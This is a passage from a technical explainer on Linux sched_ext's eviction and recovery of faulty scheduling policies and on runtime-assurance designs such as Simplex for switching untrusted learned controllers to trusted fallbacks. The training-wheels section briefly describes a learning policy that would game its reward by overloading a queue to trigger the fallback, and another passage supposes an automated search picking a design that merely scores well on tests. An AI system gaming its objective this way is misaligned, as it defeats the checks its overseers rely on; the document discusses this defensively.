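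A policy can set its own limit in milliseconds, up to 30 seconds, which is also the default. This maximum prevents a bad policy from switching the check off. A shorter limit gives faster recovery but risks evicting a policy because the machine was briefly overloaded.

The kernel scans for overdue tasks at intervals of half the limit, or every 15 seconds by default. Each scan goes through the ready tasks on every online processor and stops at the first task that has waited longer than the limit. A scan therefore catches a stalled task after it has waited between 1 and 1.5 times the limit.

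Suppose a policy loses one web thread one second after loading. When the kernel scans at 15 and 30 seconds, the thread has waited 14 and 29 seconds, both within the limit. At the 45-second mark, the wait has reached 44 seconds, which exceeds the limit, so the kernel evicts the policy. The rest of the server runs normally in the meantime.

The scan for stalled tasks runs in a kernel worker thread, which the policy schedules like any other ordinary task, so a policy that stalls everything also stalls the scan. The kernel therefore records when each scan runs and checks at every timer tick whether the time since the last one exceeds the limit. A policy cannot leave this check waiting in a queue, because the tick is a hardware interrupt rather than a task. If the last scan is too old, the kernel evicts the policy without looking for a particular stalled task.

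The Linux kernel patch includes a log message from each kind of failure. In one, the program `dbus-daemon` "failed to run for 6.478s", and in the other, the watchdog "failed to check in for 5.001s". Both times fit a five-second limit, because a scan would catch a stalled task after 5 to 7.5 seconds and the tick would catch a stalled watchdog almost exactly at 5. The kernel can therefore take longer to detect one stalled task than a complete standstill.

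Heo and Vernet also had to stop policies from blocking the timer tick. A processor does not accept interrupts, including the tick, while it is choosing its next task. The kernel calls `dispatch` again when an attempt produces nothing runnable, so a policy could keep interrupts off by repeatedly dispatching tasks that cannot run on that processor. The kernel stops retrying after a fixed number of attempts, lets the processor finish that round of scheduling, and starts a new one.

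### From eviction to the default scheduler

Removing a policy is awkward because tasks it has failed to schedule may hold locks that the kernel needs. If the removal code waited for such a lock, it could wait forever. Heo and Vernet's code therefore first gets every task running again, using only locks that a task waiting to run cannot hold, and then dismantles the policy.

1. **Claiming the exit.** The kernel records the reason for the eviction. Only the first reason counts, so later errors do not start a second removal. It also sets a flag that makes processors abandon long searches through the policy's queues.
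2. **Debug dump.** After an error, the kernel saves a description of the scheduler's state, including its tasks and event counters. It does this before emptying the policy, since there would be little to record afterwards.
3. **Bypass mode.** A helper thread with real-time priority, which the policy does not schedule, switches the machine to simple built-in scheduling. It takes each ready task off the kernel's own list and queues it again, this time without calling the policy.
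4. **Return to the fair class.** With every ready task able to run, the kernel can safely wait for locks. It briefly prevents the creation of new tasks, then goes through the list of all tasks and returns each one to its normal scheduling class. For ordinary tasks this is the fair class, which uses EEVDF.
5. **Clean-up.** The kernel waits for any callbacks still in progress, writes the reason to its log, and calls the policy's `exit` callback. It then deletes the policy's entry from the system and leaves bypass mode.

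In bypass mode, each processor has one queue and runs its tasks in order of arrival. The documentation gives the default time slice as 5 milliseconds. At every timer tick, the kernel moves the running task to the back of the queue, because the policy may have left it with an unreasonably long slice. This scheme doesn't prioritize tasks, but it only has to keep them all making progress until the fair class takes over.

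The policy may have left most tasks on a few processors, as `scx_cpu0` does. Bypass mode starts with tasks where they are, so some queues could be very long while other processors are idle. Every 500 milliseconds by default, a load balancer moves some waiting tasks from processors that have far more than the average number to less busy ones. Heo and Vernet aim only for "reasonable forward progress" at this stage. The slice and the balancing interval are adjustable, mainly for debugging.

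After recovery, the loader receives the debug dump and prints it. The dump is also available through the kernel's tracing system in case the loader has crashed. An operator can press SysRq-D to produce a dump without removing the policy, for example when a server seems slow but no task has stalled.

### A timeline for the scheduler that runs nothing

The scheduler in the previous section accepts every task and queues none of them. It does not set a time limit, so the 30-second default applies. On the hypothetical server, loading it would produce roughly this sequence, assuming that no lockup detector intervenes first:

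| Time after loading | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The policy takes over. Tasks that are waiting go into its custody and stay there. |
| 0.02 s | The last running tasks finish their 20-millisecond slices. The kernel would normally let a batch thread carry on if its processor had nothing else to run, but this policy turns that default off with the `SCX_OPS_ENQ_LAST` flag. The threads go into its custody and all eight processors go idle. |
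| 15 s | The first watchdog scan is due. Its worker thread wakes, and the policy takes custody of that too. |
| 30 s | A timer tick finds that the watchdog has not checked in for 30 seconds. The kernel evicts the policy. |
| Just after 30 s | Bypass mode starts and tasks run again. The kernel then moves them to the fair class, and the loader prints the dump. |
| About 48 s | The web service finishes the last of its backlog. |

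The last row follows from the workload. The web service receives 1,000 requests a second, so if all the clients are still waiting, 30,000 requests have built up by the time it resumes. With equal shares, its 16 threads get two thirds of the eight processors' time and the eight batch threads get the rest. The service therefore has 5.3 processors, enough for about 2,670 requests a second at 2 milliseconds each. Because 1,000 new requests still arrive each second, the backlog shrinks by about 1,670 a second and takes 18 seconds to clear.

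With a limit of 5 seconds, the same server would stop for 5 seconds and need another 3 to catch up. The limit therefore affects users here much more than the speed of removal does, at least when the removal goes smoothly. Recovery has sometimes been slow or failed altogether.

### Giving the policy only some of the tasks

A sched_ext policy normally schedules all ordinary tasks, including background and batch ones, but not real-time tasks. With the `SCX_OPS_SWITCH_PARTIAL` option, it schedules only tasks explicitly assigned to it, and other ordinary tasks stay in the fair class.

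If the hypothetical server's owner assigned only the eight batch threads to the scheduler that runs nothing, the batch job would stop without affecting the web service. The watchdog's worker thread would also stay in the fair class, so the regular scan would detect the stalled batch threads after 30 to 45 seconds.

Tasks in the fair class take precedence over those in sched_ext. This is fine when the batch job runs in sched_ext, because it can use whatever time the web service leaves. But it would be a poor way to test a policy on the web service. The eight batch threads never sleep and could occupy all eight processors, so the web threads would run very little, however good their policy was.

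Recent kernels can also divide control among several policies. The main policy manages the machine, and others, called sub-schedulers, each manage a control group, a set of tasks that Linux handles together, such as a container. The Linux kernel documentation for version 7.1 lists a counter for sub-schedulers, but according to comments in the source, support for multiple schedulers is still in progress.

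When a sub-scheduler fails, the kernel puts only that group's tasks into bypass mode. The parent policy stays active, and its processors regularly take tasks from the failed group's queues. The kernel then prepares each of the group's tasks and hands it to the parent policy. A container with a bad policy can therefore recover without disturbing the scheduling of other containers.

This containment has some gaps:

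- The group falls back to its parent policy, not to EEVDF. If the parent is also a learned policy, the group has moved from one untrusted policy to another.
- If the parent's code fails while accepting a task, the kernel evicts the parent as well.
- Evicting the main policy removes every sub-scheduler below it.
- Each policy can have its own time limit, and the kernel blames an overdue task on the policy that manages it. But a stalled watchdog or a processor lockup counts against the main policy, even if a sub-scheduler caused it.

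Partial switching is the simpler protection because tasks outside the experiment stay with the default scheduler. Sub-schedulers are more useful when several groups need different policies at once.

### Reserved processor time

Real-time tasks take precedence over sched_ext tasks, so a busy real-time program could monopolize a processor. The watchdog might then remove a policy for delays the policy could not prevent. To avoid this, the current source reserves some processor time for sched_ext tasks using a deadline server, a kernel mechanism that ranks above real-time tasks and gives tasks from a lower class a set allowance of time. The reservation also helps under partial switching, when fair-class tasks could otherwise crowd out sched_ext tasks.

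The reservation does not protect tasks from their own policy. When the deadline server's turn comes, the kernel picks a task through the usual queues and callbacks. If the policy has put nothing in a queue, as with the scheduler that runs nothing, the kernel has no task to pick.

When the kernel evicts a policy that controlled all ordinary tasks, it transfers the CPU time reserved for the sched_ext class to the fair class. The transfer can fail if someone manually enlarged the sched_ext reservation while the policy was loaded. In that case neither class has reserved time, and the kernel logs a warning and continues removing the policy.

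### Loading the policy again

Once the removal is complete, the kernel can accept another policy. The removal code does not blacklist the old one or impose a waiting period. If the kernel removed the policy because a processor went online or offline, it passes the loader a code suggesting a restart, since the policy may work well with the new set of processors.

Restarting the loader is much riskier after a stall. Suppose a service manager on the hypothetical server restarts the loader whenever it exits. If the loader exits after each eviction and then reloads the scheduler that runs nothing, the server stops for another 30 seconds each time. Even though each eviction works correctly, the web service runs only briefly before the next load. The kernel counts policy loads since the machine started, so an operator can spot the repetition, but the loader, the service manager or the operator has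 to stop it.

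## How well have eviction and recovery worked in practice?

The Linux kernel documentation overstates sched_ext's safety when it claims that no policy can compromise system integrity. Since sched_ext entered Linux in version 6.12, in late 2024, its developers have fixed faults that could freeze a machine, including several in the recovery code. The best-documented fault begins with processors competing for a lock.

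### A queue that locks up the machine

In November 2025 Tejun Heo, who co-wrote sched_ext, sent the other Linux kernel developers 14 patches for cases in which the kernel could not remove a bad policy. One is a lockup that can occur when all processors share a single queue. Each processor has to take the queue's lock and then search past tasks pinned to (allowed to run only on) other processors. Only one processor can hold the lock at a time, and the others do not accept interrupts while they wait. Even the example scheduler `scx_simple` can cause this lockup if enough tasks are pinned.

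Suppose 192 processors share a queue of 20,000 tasks in 20 equal groups, each pinned to its own set of processors. In the worst order, a processor checks 19,000 tasks it can't run before it reaches one it can. If each check takes 100 nanoseconds, the search takes 1.9 milliseconds. A processor that has to wait for the other 191 to search first waits 0.36 seconds, and then gets one task. The 100 nanoseconds is a guess, but the wait grows with both the number of processors and the number of tasks.

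The sched_ext watchdog may never trigger, because its last resort is a check at each timer tick and the waiting processors do not accept timer interrupts. Heo reports that the first sign of trouble can be a hard lockup, the kernel's term for a processor that has stopped handling interrupts.

Eviction could then fail too, because bypass mode, the simple scheduling that takes over during removal, also used shared queues. The first version had one queue for the whole machine, which could freeze machines where each group of processors, called a node, has its own memory. Developers gave each node a separate queue and added short delays to reduce competition for the locks. Dan Schatzberg then found that these queues could also jam when many threads were pinned to different small sets of processors. The processors were so busy searching the queues that bypass mode never finished starting.

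Heo's Linux kernel patch for bypass mode introduced the current design, with one queue per processor. This design needs a load balancer because tasks can pile up on a few processors. Another patch makes processors stop their searches as soon as an eviction begins.

Heo also connected eviction to the kernel's hard-lockup detector. In his Linux kernel patch, he acknowledges that trying eviction first can delay the detector's own response by one polling period, but he considers this acceptable because the only other remedy for a hard lockup is to crash the machine. All of these changes are in Linux 6.19, according to the Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'sched_ext-for-6.19'*.

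Heo tested the patches on a 192-processor AMD server with about 20,000 runnable tasks. For the shared-queue case, he ran `scx_simple` with the tasks in 20 groups pinned to different sets of processors. He reports that the machine "can now reliably survive" and evict the policy, but doesn't give a recovery time or the number of runs. He also tested `scx_cpu0`, which sends every task to processor 0. Removing it left tasks hung before the patches were applied, but took about a second afterward.

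That second does not include the time needed to detect the problem. If all 20,000 tasks use 20-millisecond slices on one processor, a full round takes 400 seconds. By default, the watchdog allows a wait of 30 seconds before it intervenes, so most of the disruption would come before the eviction.

### Faults in the recovery code

The new connection to the hard-lockup detector soon needed fixes. The detector can use a non-maskable interrupt (NMI), which reaches a processor even when ordinary interrupts are disabled. Code that runs in an NMI must not wait for a lock, because the interrupted processor may hold that lock and cannot release it until the NMI ends.

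In December 2025 Joel Fernandes warned Linux kernel developers that the eviction code saved a stack trace, which could cause a deadlock in an NMI on some types of processor. In April 2026 Heo found that support for sub-schedulers had added an unsafe lock to the same code. His patch moved the eviction out of the NMI and into an ordinary interrupt. A processor in a hard lockup does not take ordinary interrupts, so the postponed eviction never ran when a processor detected its own lockup.

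Heo's July 2026 Linux kernel patch starts the eviction directly from the NMI, without the lock. It also fixes a bug that suppressed the kernel's lockup report. The earlier code signalled to the detector that recovery was under way whenever a policy was loaded, even if the eviction had been refused. The rest of the patch series deals with tracing programs, which can call some sched_ext functions from an NMI. A bad argument from such a program could deadlock the machine while the kernel was reporting the error.

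These repairs are part of Linux 7.3, which is expected in October 2026 according to It's FOSS's *Linux 7.3 is Shaping Up to Be One of The Most Performance-Focused*. In the April patch, Heo calls the lockup handler "best-effort recovery", which is more accurate than the documentation's guarantee.

An older fault could have stopped any eviction caused by an error. Heo described it to Linux kernel developers in February 2026:

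1. A task running kernel code detects an error and claims the eviction.
2. Before the task can wake the helper thread that carries out the removal, the kernel switches the processor to another task.
3. The first task now needs the faulty policy to run it again, and the policy doesn't.
4. The helper never starts. The kernel ignores further errors because the first task has already claimed the eviction, so the machine stays frozen.

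The interval between claiming the eviction and waking the helper is very short, so this would be rare. The fix prevents the kernel from switching tasks during that interval. Heo first thought a recent change had introduced the fault, but Andrea Righi, another sched_ext developer, pointed out that it had been there since the original version. Heo then marked the fix for every maintained kernel from 6.12 onwards. His description does not mention any machine on which the freeze had happened.

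Other faults show how many parts of the kernel a scheduler touches:

- Core scheduling is a security feature that controls which tasks may share a physical processor core. Torvalds, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *History log of /linux/kernel/sched/ext/sub.c*, describe how two selections for the same core could corrupt each other's records under sched_ext and hang the machine. The mistake was in the kernel, so a correct policy could have triggered it.
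- A policy with sub-schedulers could keep sending a task to a processor it had no right to use. The kernel kept rejecting the task and handing it back, and this work took precedence over the timer. The watchdog could not run until the hard-lockup detector stepped in. The kernel now counts these rejections and evicts the policy responsible.
- Loading and removing a policy could leave the kernel's migration threads, which move tasks between processors, in a lower scheduling class than before. The machine kept running, but the removal had not fully restored the original state. Linux 6.19 includes the fix.
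- A processor going offline could wait forever for a task that the policy still held. Kernel Dispatch's *Linux mainline* (2026) lists the fix among changes from the first week of October 2026.
- The sequence numbers that let the kernel reject outdated dispatch requests were not always unique. Each processor kept its own count, so a task that moved could receive the same number twice. The kernel could then mistake an old request for a current one. Kernel Dispatch reports a fix for this in the same week.
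- A task moved out of a sub-scheduler's control group could keep a pointer to that sub-scheduler after the kernel had freed it. Righi (2026), in *Assorted sub-scheduler and cgroup fixes*, hit a crash in testing that Heo traced to this mistake.

At least one lockup report concerns a scheduler in real use. *sched_ext/lavd hard lockup in old call_rcu_tasks_generic needadjust path*, from June 2026, involves `scx_lavd`, a scheduler for interactive programs. The report tentatively explains that a processor was holding a lock while cleaning up after a finished task. The clean-up caused the kernel to print a routine message, and printing it meant waking another task, which required the same lock. The processor was then waiting for a lock it already held. If this is right, no scheduling decision caused the lockup, and later kernel changes cited in the report may have already fixed the problem.

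The list shows that released kernels contained faults that could freeze a machine under sched_ext. An operator relying on eviction therefore needs to keep the kernel up to date, since a server still on the original 6.12 would have the February fault. The list can't be used as a failure rate, because developers found some of these faults by reading code or running extreme tests, and they rarely noted in the fixes whether a production machine was affected.

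### Running a stranded task without evicting the policy

Linux 7.3 also adds a milder response to one kind of stall, in which a task previously waited until the watchdog evicted the whole policy. The stall occurs when the main policy gives a processor to a sub-scheduler but one of the main policy's own tasks is pinned to that processor, so the main policy has nowhere it is allowed to send the task.

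If the policy requests it when queueing the task, the kernel can now run the task itself, using 2 per cent of the processor's time by default. On the hypothetical web server, that is 20 milliseconds a second, enough for ten requests that need 2 milliseconds each. A task that would have stalled now runs, but with the wrong share of the processor's time. Torvalds, Heo and colleagues describe the change as turning a failure that would kill the scheduler into "bounded degradation".

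If tasks need more than the 2 per cent of emergency time for long, the kernel selects a sub-scheduler to evict. The watchdog would select the one whose task had waited too long, even if another sub-scheduler had filled the queue. The new code instead tracks how much emergency time each sub-scheduler has used recently, and evicts the heaviest user once the oldest task has waited about 4 seconds.

### Tests with deliberately bad schedulers

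The kernel source includes self-tests that load faulty policies and check that the kernel rejects or removes them. Some cover direct dispatch, where a policy puts a task straight into a queue as it wakes. The changes for Linux 7.3 include a fix for such failure tests, which gave unreliable results on busy machines, where recovery is hardest. Developers add tests as they find faults, and the October 2026 fix for moving tasks between processors came with a new one.

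`scx_cpu0` tests recovery directly. Hillion (2025) presented another bad scheduler, `scx_chaos`, which can delay tasks and randomly reduce processor frequency. Developers use it to expose race conditions, which are bugs that appear only when events happen in a certain order. `scx_chaos` can make scheduling much worse without being unloaded, so it tests other software more than it tests eviction.

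Ordinary schedulers also need testing under overload. *Writing production ready schedulers with sched_ext*, a slide deck by Hillion and Hodges, includes a test that runs 3,000 processor-intensive programs for 35 seconds and requires applications to still function. Such a test can reveal a policy that starves tasks, but it might not reveal the shared-queue lockup, which depends on tasks being pinned to different processors.

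### What production use shows

Operators have been willing to use sched_ext on a very large scale. *sched_ext status and plans*, a slide deck from the 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference, reports that `scx_layered`, which sorts programs into groups with different scheduling rules, was already on more than a million machines. Meta is a major user. LWN's *What's scheduled for sched_ext* describes Meta's use of `scx_layered` for web workloads, and *Accelerating AI training fleets with sched_ext* (Lu, Andrei and Somaru, 2025) covers its use on machines that train AI models.

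Meta (2026) gives the most detailed account, which covers the servers that select advertisements. When Meta upgraded these servers to Linux 6.9, the new EEVDF scheduler increased latency, so some machines had to stay on Linux 6.4. Engineers then wrote a sched_ext policy that divides processors into two adjustable pools, one for urgent work on requests and one for everything else.

| Deployment | Policy | Reported scale | Reported result |
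|---|---|---|---|
| Several services, 2024 | `scx_layered` | More than 1 million machines | "Significant" gains, without a figure |
| Meta, AI training, 2025 | `scx_layered` | Tens of thousands of GPUs | 9 per cent better GPU utilization for some models |
| Meta, advertising, 2026 | Custom policy | More than 5 million requests a second across the fleet | 28 per cent lower p99 latency when retrieving advertisements |
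| Valve's Steam Deck | `scx_lavd` | No figure | No figure |

Meta's 28 per cent figure comes from comparing Linux 6.4 under the older CFS scheduler with Linux 6.9 under sched_ext, so other changes between the two kernels may have contributed. Two later updates changed only the policy, so they give cleaner evidence of its effect. Together they reduced p99 latency by another 60 per cent and timeouts on urgent work by 18 per cent.

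Google's experience is harder to assess because *How Google uses eBPF to boost RPC performance at scale* (Sandle, 2026) gives no fleet size or failure figures. Sandle reports that Google's engineers first built custom schedulers with ghOSt, the company's own framework, and now use sched_ext.

None of these operators has published how often the kernel evicts a policy or how often eviction fails, and no fleet's rate of failed recovery appears to be public. Companies with large deployments keep expanding them, which suggests that failures are uncommon enough not to deter them, but failures could still occur at a low rate. If one machine in 100,000 failed to recover each year, the operator of a million machines would lose ten a year and could simply reboot them, while the same fault would cause an outage for someone with a single server.

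Meta changes the scheduling policy it uses for advertising by restarting the scheduler program, which unloads the old policy and loads the new one. These updates regularly test removal under normal conditions, which is some indirect evidence that eviction works. Emergency eviction is harder because tasks may already be stuck and processors may not be responding.

Even a successful eviction would worsen latency on Meta's advertising servers, because they would return to EEVDF, the scheduler whose latency led Meta to write the policy.

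### The debate over merging sched_ext

*Sched_ext at LPC 2024* (Corbet, 2024) recounts that sched_ext was controversial from the time its developers first proposed it in late 2022. *Linux 6.12* (Leemhuis) also describes much debate before sched_ext entered the kernel. Sched_ext's *Overview* presents the developers' case for it and responds to two main objections.

One objection to sched_ext was that people should improve Linux's existing scheduler instead. The developers replied that good general ideas from sched_ext could still go into CFS, then the default, but that CFS had to suit everyone and could not include rules for one application or type of machine. Changing CFS was also slow, because testing a modification meant reinstalling the kernel, rebooting, and often waiting hours for a service's caches to refill.

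The other objection was fragmentation, since fewer people may work on the shared scheduler if each company can load its own. The developers conceded this risk, but argued that anyone keeping a private policy would still have to maintain it as the kernel changed, just like a private patch, and that the verifier requires policies to carry an open-source licence. Meta and Google also promised to publish schedulers of wider interest.

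Later events support both sides. Meta wrote its own policy after a slowdown under EEVDF, and it now says its critical services can stay fast regardless of changes to the standard scheduler. This is close to what the critics feared. On the other hand, Meta has also adopted `scx_lavd`, which began as a scheduler for Valve's handheld console. Slashdot's *Meta Is Using The Linux Scheduler Designed For Valve's Steam Deck* (2025) reports that Meta engineers call it their new default for servers that need no specialized scheduler. A Linux Plumbers Conference talk (2025) covered adapting it to larger machines.

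The developers compared the safety of sched_ext with that of loading a scheduler as an ordinary kernel module, where a small mistake can crash the machine or corrupt its memory. Sched_ext is clearly safer than a module, because the verifier blocks many such mistakes and the kernel can usually recover from a stall. The faults found since the merge are evidence against the stronger claim that no policy can harm the system.

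### How far this applies to learned policies

Almost all of this experience comes from policies that engineers wrote. The *Overview* describes one exception, an experiment at Meta with a small neural network that predicted whether a running task would soon give up its processor. If so, a waiting task could stay on that processor and reuse data in its cache instead of moving to an idle processor. The network had one hidden layer of 16 units and used recent counts of 64 system calls. Its predictions were 87 per cent accurate, and throughput on a benchmark of the Nginx web server rose by 15 per cent. The experiment produced no results on eviction or recovery.

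The kernel removes a learned policy with the same code as any other, so the faults and fixes above apply equally, but learned policies may fail more or less often. An engineer who knows about the shared-queue problem can avoid it, whereas an automated search may choose a single queue because it scores well on a test without pinned tasks. Even if Meta published an eviction rate for its fleet, it would be a poor estimate of the rate for schedulers that a program generates and replaces many times a day.

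## When does switching to a default guarantee safety?

Evicting a learned policy, even flawlessly, helps only if the default scheduler can still recover the machine when it takes over. Control engineers have worked on the same problem since the 1990s, for aircraft and other systems in which a bad controller can cause an accident. In their approach, called runtime assurance, an untrusted controller normally runs the system, and a monitor hands control to a trusted one before safety is lost. They have defined precisely when the handover is early enough.

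### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha of the University of Illinois and his colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, the best-known form of runtime assurance. It has an untrusted controller that performs well, a simple trusted controller, and a rule for switching between them. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) traces the architecture to the need to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems.

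Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose a programmer has proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove that a fast one is. A small trusted program lets the fast one rearrange the list but not add, change or delete items, then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

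Physical systems are harder, because a monitor often can't tell whether a command is correct. It can still predict the resulting state. Simplex rejects a command that might make the system unstable and accepts all others. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the secondary one can handle.

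Sha lists three properties that engineers have to verify, and each has a counterpart in sched_ext:

- **Protection.** Faults in the untrusted part must not corrupt the trusted part. In sched_ext, this is mainly the verifier's job.
- **Timeliness.** The trusted part must run on time. The timer-tick check and bypass mode serve this purpose, and many of the recovery faults that developers have fixed were failures of timeliness.
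- **Fault tolerance.** The trusted part must work correctly despite the faults. Here, sched_ext relies on the default scheduler.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the trusted controller does not have to do everything the untrusted one does. A default scheduler can therefore be slower than the learned policy and still be a good fallback, as long as it maintains the system's guarantees.

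### Safe states and recoverable states

A state is safe if it breaks none of the system's rules. A safe state is recoverable if the trusted controller can start from it and keep the system safe from then on.

*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which a number must stay between −3 and 8. In each control cycle, the number either rises by 2 or falls by 1. The trusted controller makes it fall if it is between 0 and 5, makes it rise if it is between −5 and 0, and otherwise leaves its direction unchanged.

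Suppose the number is 6 and rising. This state is safe because 6 is below the limit of 8, but it is not recoverable, because the trusted controller does not change the direction and the number goes to 8 and then to 10.

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, define this formally. Let B be the set of unsafe states, and let D(q, S) be the state that follows q after one step of the trusted controller S. A set of states R is recoverable if:

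- R and B have no state in common, and
- D(q, S) is in R for every state q in R.

Once the trusted controller takes over inside R, it can never leave R, and R contains nothing unsafe.

### The switching condition

A fallback can fail to prevent a crash if the untrusted controller may continue whenever the next state is safe. Miller and colleagues show this with only three states: a start, a middle and a crash. At the start, the trusted controller stays put, while the untrusted one moves to the middle. The rule allows this move because the middle is itself safe, but from there both controllers lead to the crash. Checking a fixed number of further steps does not solve the problem, because the crash could lie beyond them at the end of a longer chain of such middle states.

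The monitor should instead test whether the coming states are recoverable. It must also allow for delay. Suppose it checks the system every h seconds, and a switch takes up to d seconds to take effect. The condition is then:

*Let the untrusted controller continue only if every state it could reach within the next h + d seconds is recoverable. Otherwise, switch now.*

If the system passes this check before the untrusted controller starts, it stays safe from then on:

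1. A successful check covers the time until the next check, plus the time needed for a switch.
2. If the next check also succeeds, the same is true again.
3. If it fails, the monitor orders a switch. The previous check was h seconds ago and covered h + d seconds, so the system will remain recoverable for the d seconds that the switch takes.
4. The trusted controller therefore takes over in a recoverable state and keeps the system safe.

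Miller and colleagues use the same argument to prove the single-step version without delay. The argument requires a correct list of the states the untrusted controller could reach, but it does not depend on how the controller works, so it applies to neural networks and generated programs as well as hand-written code.

### How the guarantee fails

If detection or switching takes longer than the monitor allows for, the system may no longer be recoverable when the trusted controller takes over. Nesti and colleagues accepted some of this risk when they built a Simplex system to balance a real pendulum under a neural network's control. Their monitor had little computing time, so it checked the pendulum's present state rather than predicting the next one. They acknowledge that a single bad command could in principle push the pendulum beyond recovery between checks. This never happened in their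 experiments, and they had deliberately underestimated the recoverable region, which left a safety margin but did not prove that the pendulum would always be recoverable.

The researchers also tested a small rover with a top speed of about 3 metres a second. Its margin is its braking distance. The monitor lowers the speed limit in stages as the rover nears a wall, and finally stops it. They had to set the speed limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor.

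The guarantee also fails if the trusted controller is unsafe. Many designs assume that it is correct without proving it, and Maderbacher and colleagues warn that this forfeits every guarantee Simplex is meant to provide. An adequate controller can also become inadequate when the hardware changes or breaks. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) therefore uses a more robust fallback controller and adds a switching rule that covers some physical failures.

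Having two controllers also helps little if they share a flaw. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives this as a reason to build them from different algorithms or sensors. For example, a scheduler trained to imitate the default could copy its mistakes. Engineers trust Linux's default scheduler mainly because of long experience with it, much as Boeing trusted the 747's control laws, but the scheduler has had defects of its own.

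Switching to the default scheduler cannot undo harm that has already happened. If every request must get an answer within five seconds, a request that has waited six has already missed its deadline. To prevent this, a monitor must act before the deadline. The sched_ext watchdog cannot prevent long waits because it ends them only after a task has exceeded its limit.

Research on autonomous driving has the same gap. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly protects a vehicle from immediate dangers such as collisions, without checking whether it can still complete its journey.

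### What a delay does to a queue

The effect of a late switch is easy to calculate for a simple queue. Suppose 800 requests arrive each second, and the default scheduler can serve 1,000 a second in order of arrival. A learned policy fails and stops serving requests when 1,000 are already waiting.

If the default takes over after T seconds, the backlog is 1,000 + 800T requests. The default then serves 1,000 requests a second while 800 more arrive, so the backlog shrinks by 200 a second. Clearing it takes (1,000 + 800T) / 200 = 5 + 4T seconds, so each extra second of delay adds four seconds of recovery.

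| | Default takes over after 1 second | Default takes over after 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Requests waiting at takeover | 1,800 | 25,000 |
| Time to clear the backlog | 9 seconds | 125 seconds |
| Wait for a request that arrives at takeover | 1.8 seconds | 25 seconds |
| New requests that wait more than 5 seconds | None | 104,000 |

The last row counts requests that arrive after the policy fails. With the longer delay, every request that arrives during the 30-second failure or in the 100 seconds after the default takes over is late. At 800 requests a second, that makes 104,000 late requests, most of which arrive while the default scheduler is working correctly.

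Whether a 30-second delay is acceptable depends on what the system has promised:

- **The backlog eventually clears.** Every backlog is recoverable, because the default serves requests faster than they arrive. A late switch still works.
- **The queue never holds more than 20,000 requests.** Any backlog up to 20,000 is recoverable. But 24,000 requests arrive in 30 seconds, so a monitor that needs 30 seconds cannot keep this promise even if the queue starts empty. One that needs a second can wait until the backlog reaches 19,200.
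- **Every new request gets an answer within 5 seconds.** The first request to arrive after the failure waits T + 1 seconds, so the default has to take over within 4 seconds.

If requests arrived at 1,100 a second, the backlog would grow by 100 requests a second even under the default, so no state would be recoverable for any of these guarantees.

With the sched_ext watchdog's default 30-second limit, eviction can provide the first guarantee but not the other two. It restores progress but can't undo the deadline misses that have already occurred.

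### Training wheels for a learning policy

A policy that learns while it runs has to make mistakes to improve, so late switching becomes a routine problem. *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) proposes a form of runtime assurance for such policies, called training wheels. In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions and adjusts itself according to a numerical reward. With training wheels, a simple fallback policy takes over whenever the learner puts the system in an unsafe state, and the learner is penalized for the time the fallback spends in control.

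The experiment used a simulated load balancer, which distributes requests among ten servers of different speeds. For each request, a small neural network chooses a server and decides how long to wait before sending a duplicate to another server. A duplicate can finish sooner when the original request is stuck behind slow work, but too many duplicates overload the servers.

The fallback takes over when any server's queue reaches 100 requests. It sends each request to the shortest queue, without duplicates, until all the queues are empty. If the total load is below the servers' total capacity, this policy is stable, meaning it eventually clears the queues from any starting point.

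The penalty solves a problem that the fallback creates. An untrained network makes nearly random choices, so the fallback does better than it does. Without a penalty, the network would learn to fill a queue quickly so that the fallback would take over, and could get stuck doing this. The training therefore minimises

(total response time) + 500 × (time spent in fallback).

Mao and colleagues prove that if the best possible policy never enters the forbidden states, then forbidding them does not change which policy is best. The proof assumes an infinite penalty, but the experiment used a penalty of 500. The proof also does not cover cases where the best policy would sometimes let a queue grow past 100.

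The researchers suddenly changed the workload three times, increasing the share of small requests, doubling the arrival rate, and shuffling the server speeds. After each change, the network soon drove a queue past 100 requests and the fallback took over. While the network adapted, the longest queue stayed below 300 requests and response times below 100 milliseconds. In an otherwise similar network without the fallback, queues began growing without limit in the first 1 per cent of the experiment.

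After adapting, the network also reduced average and 90th-percentile response times by 9.8 per cent on the first workload and 11.5 per cent on the third, compared with the best fixed rule.

Mao and colleagues' results are good evidence that a learner can improve while a fallback protects it, at least in a simulation where the monitor always works and sees every queue. The queue threshold of 100 was an early warning, since queues grew well beyond it before the fallback brought them down. During early training, response times occasionally exceeded 100 milliseconds even with the fallback in place. Their claim that the learner never does worse than the fallback is too strong, because the learner can build up a queue before the fallback takes over.

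Switching to a default suits schedulers better than vehicles, because many computer systems have a simple policy that is known to be stable, whereas a self-driving car has no action that is guaranteed to be safe in every situation.

### The cost of switching too early

A monitor that switches to a trusted fallback at the smallest sign of danger keeps the system safe by rarely using the untrusted controller. Miller and colleagues measured this drawback in a flight simulation in which one aircraft follows another among buildings and other obstacles. The untrusted controller adjusts the following aircraft's speed to keep up with the leader, while the trusted one steers in a similar way but does not accelerate.

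One study compared two switching rules. The cautious rule calculates a region containing everywhere the aircraft could go in the near future, and switches if that region touches an obstacle or the leader. The region is deliberately too large, to allow for uncertainty. The other rule is a neural network, trained with a reward for each step that the untrusted controller flies and a large penalty for a collision.

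In 100 simulated flights with each rule, the aircraft never collided. The cautious rule gave control to the trusted controller 52 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the learned rule. This suggests the cautious rule intervened needlessly for about 41 per cent of the flight time. The estimate is rough because the aircraft follows different paths under the two rules.

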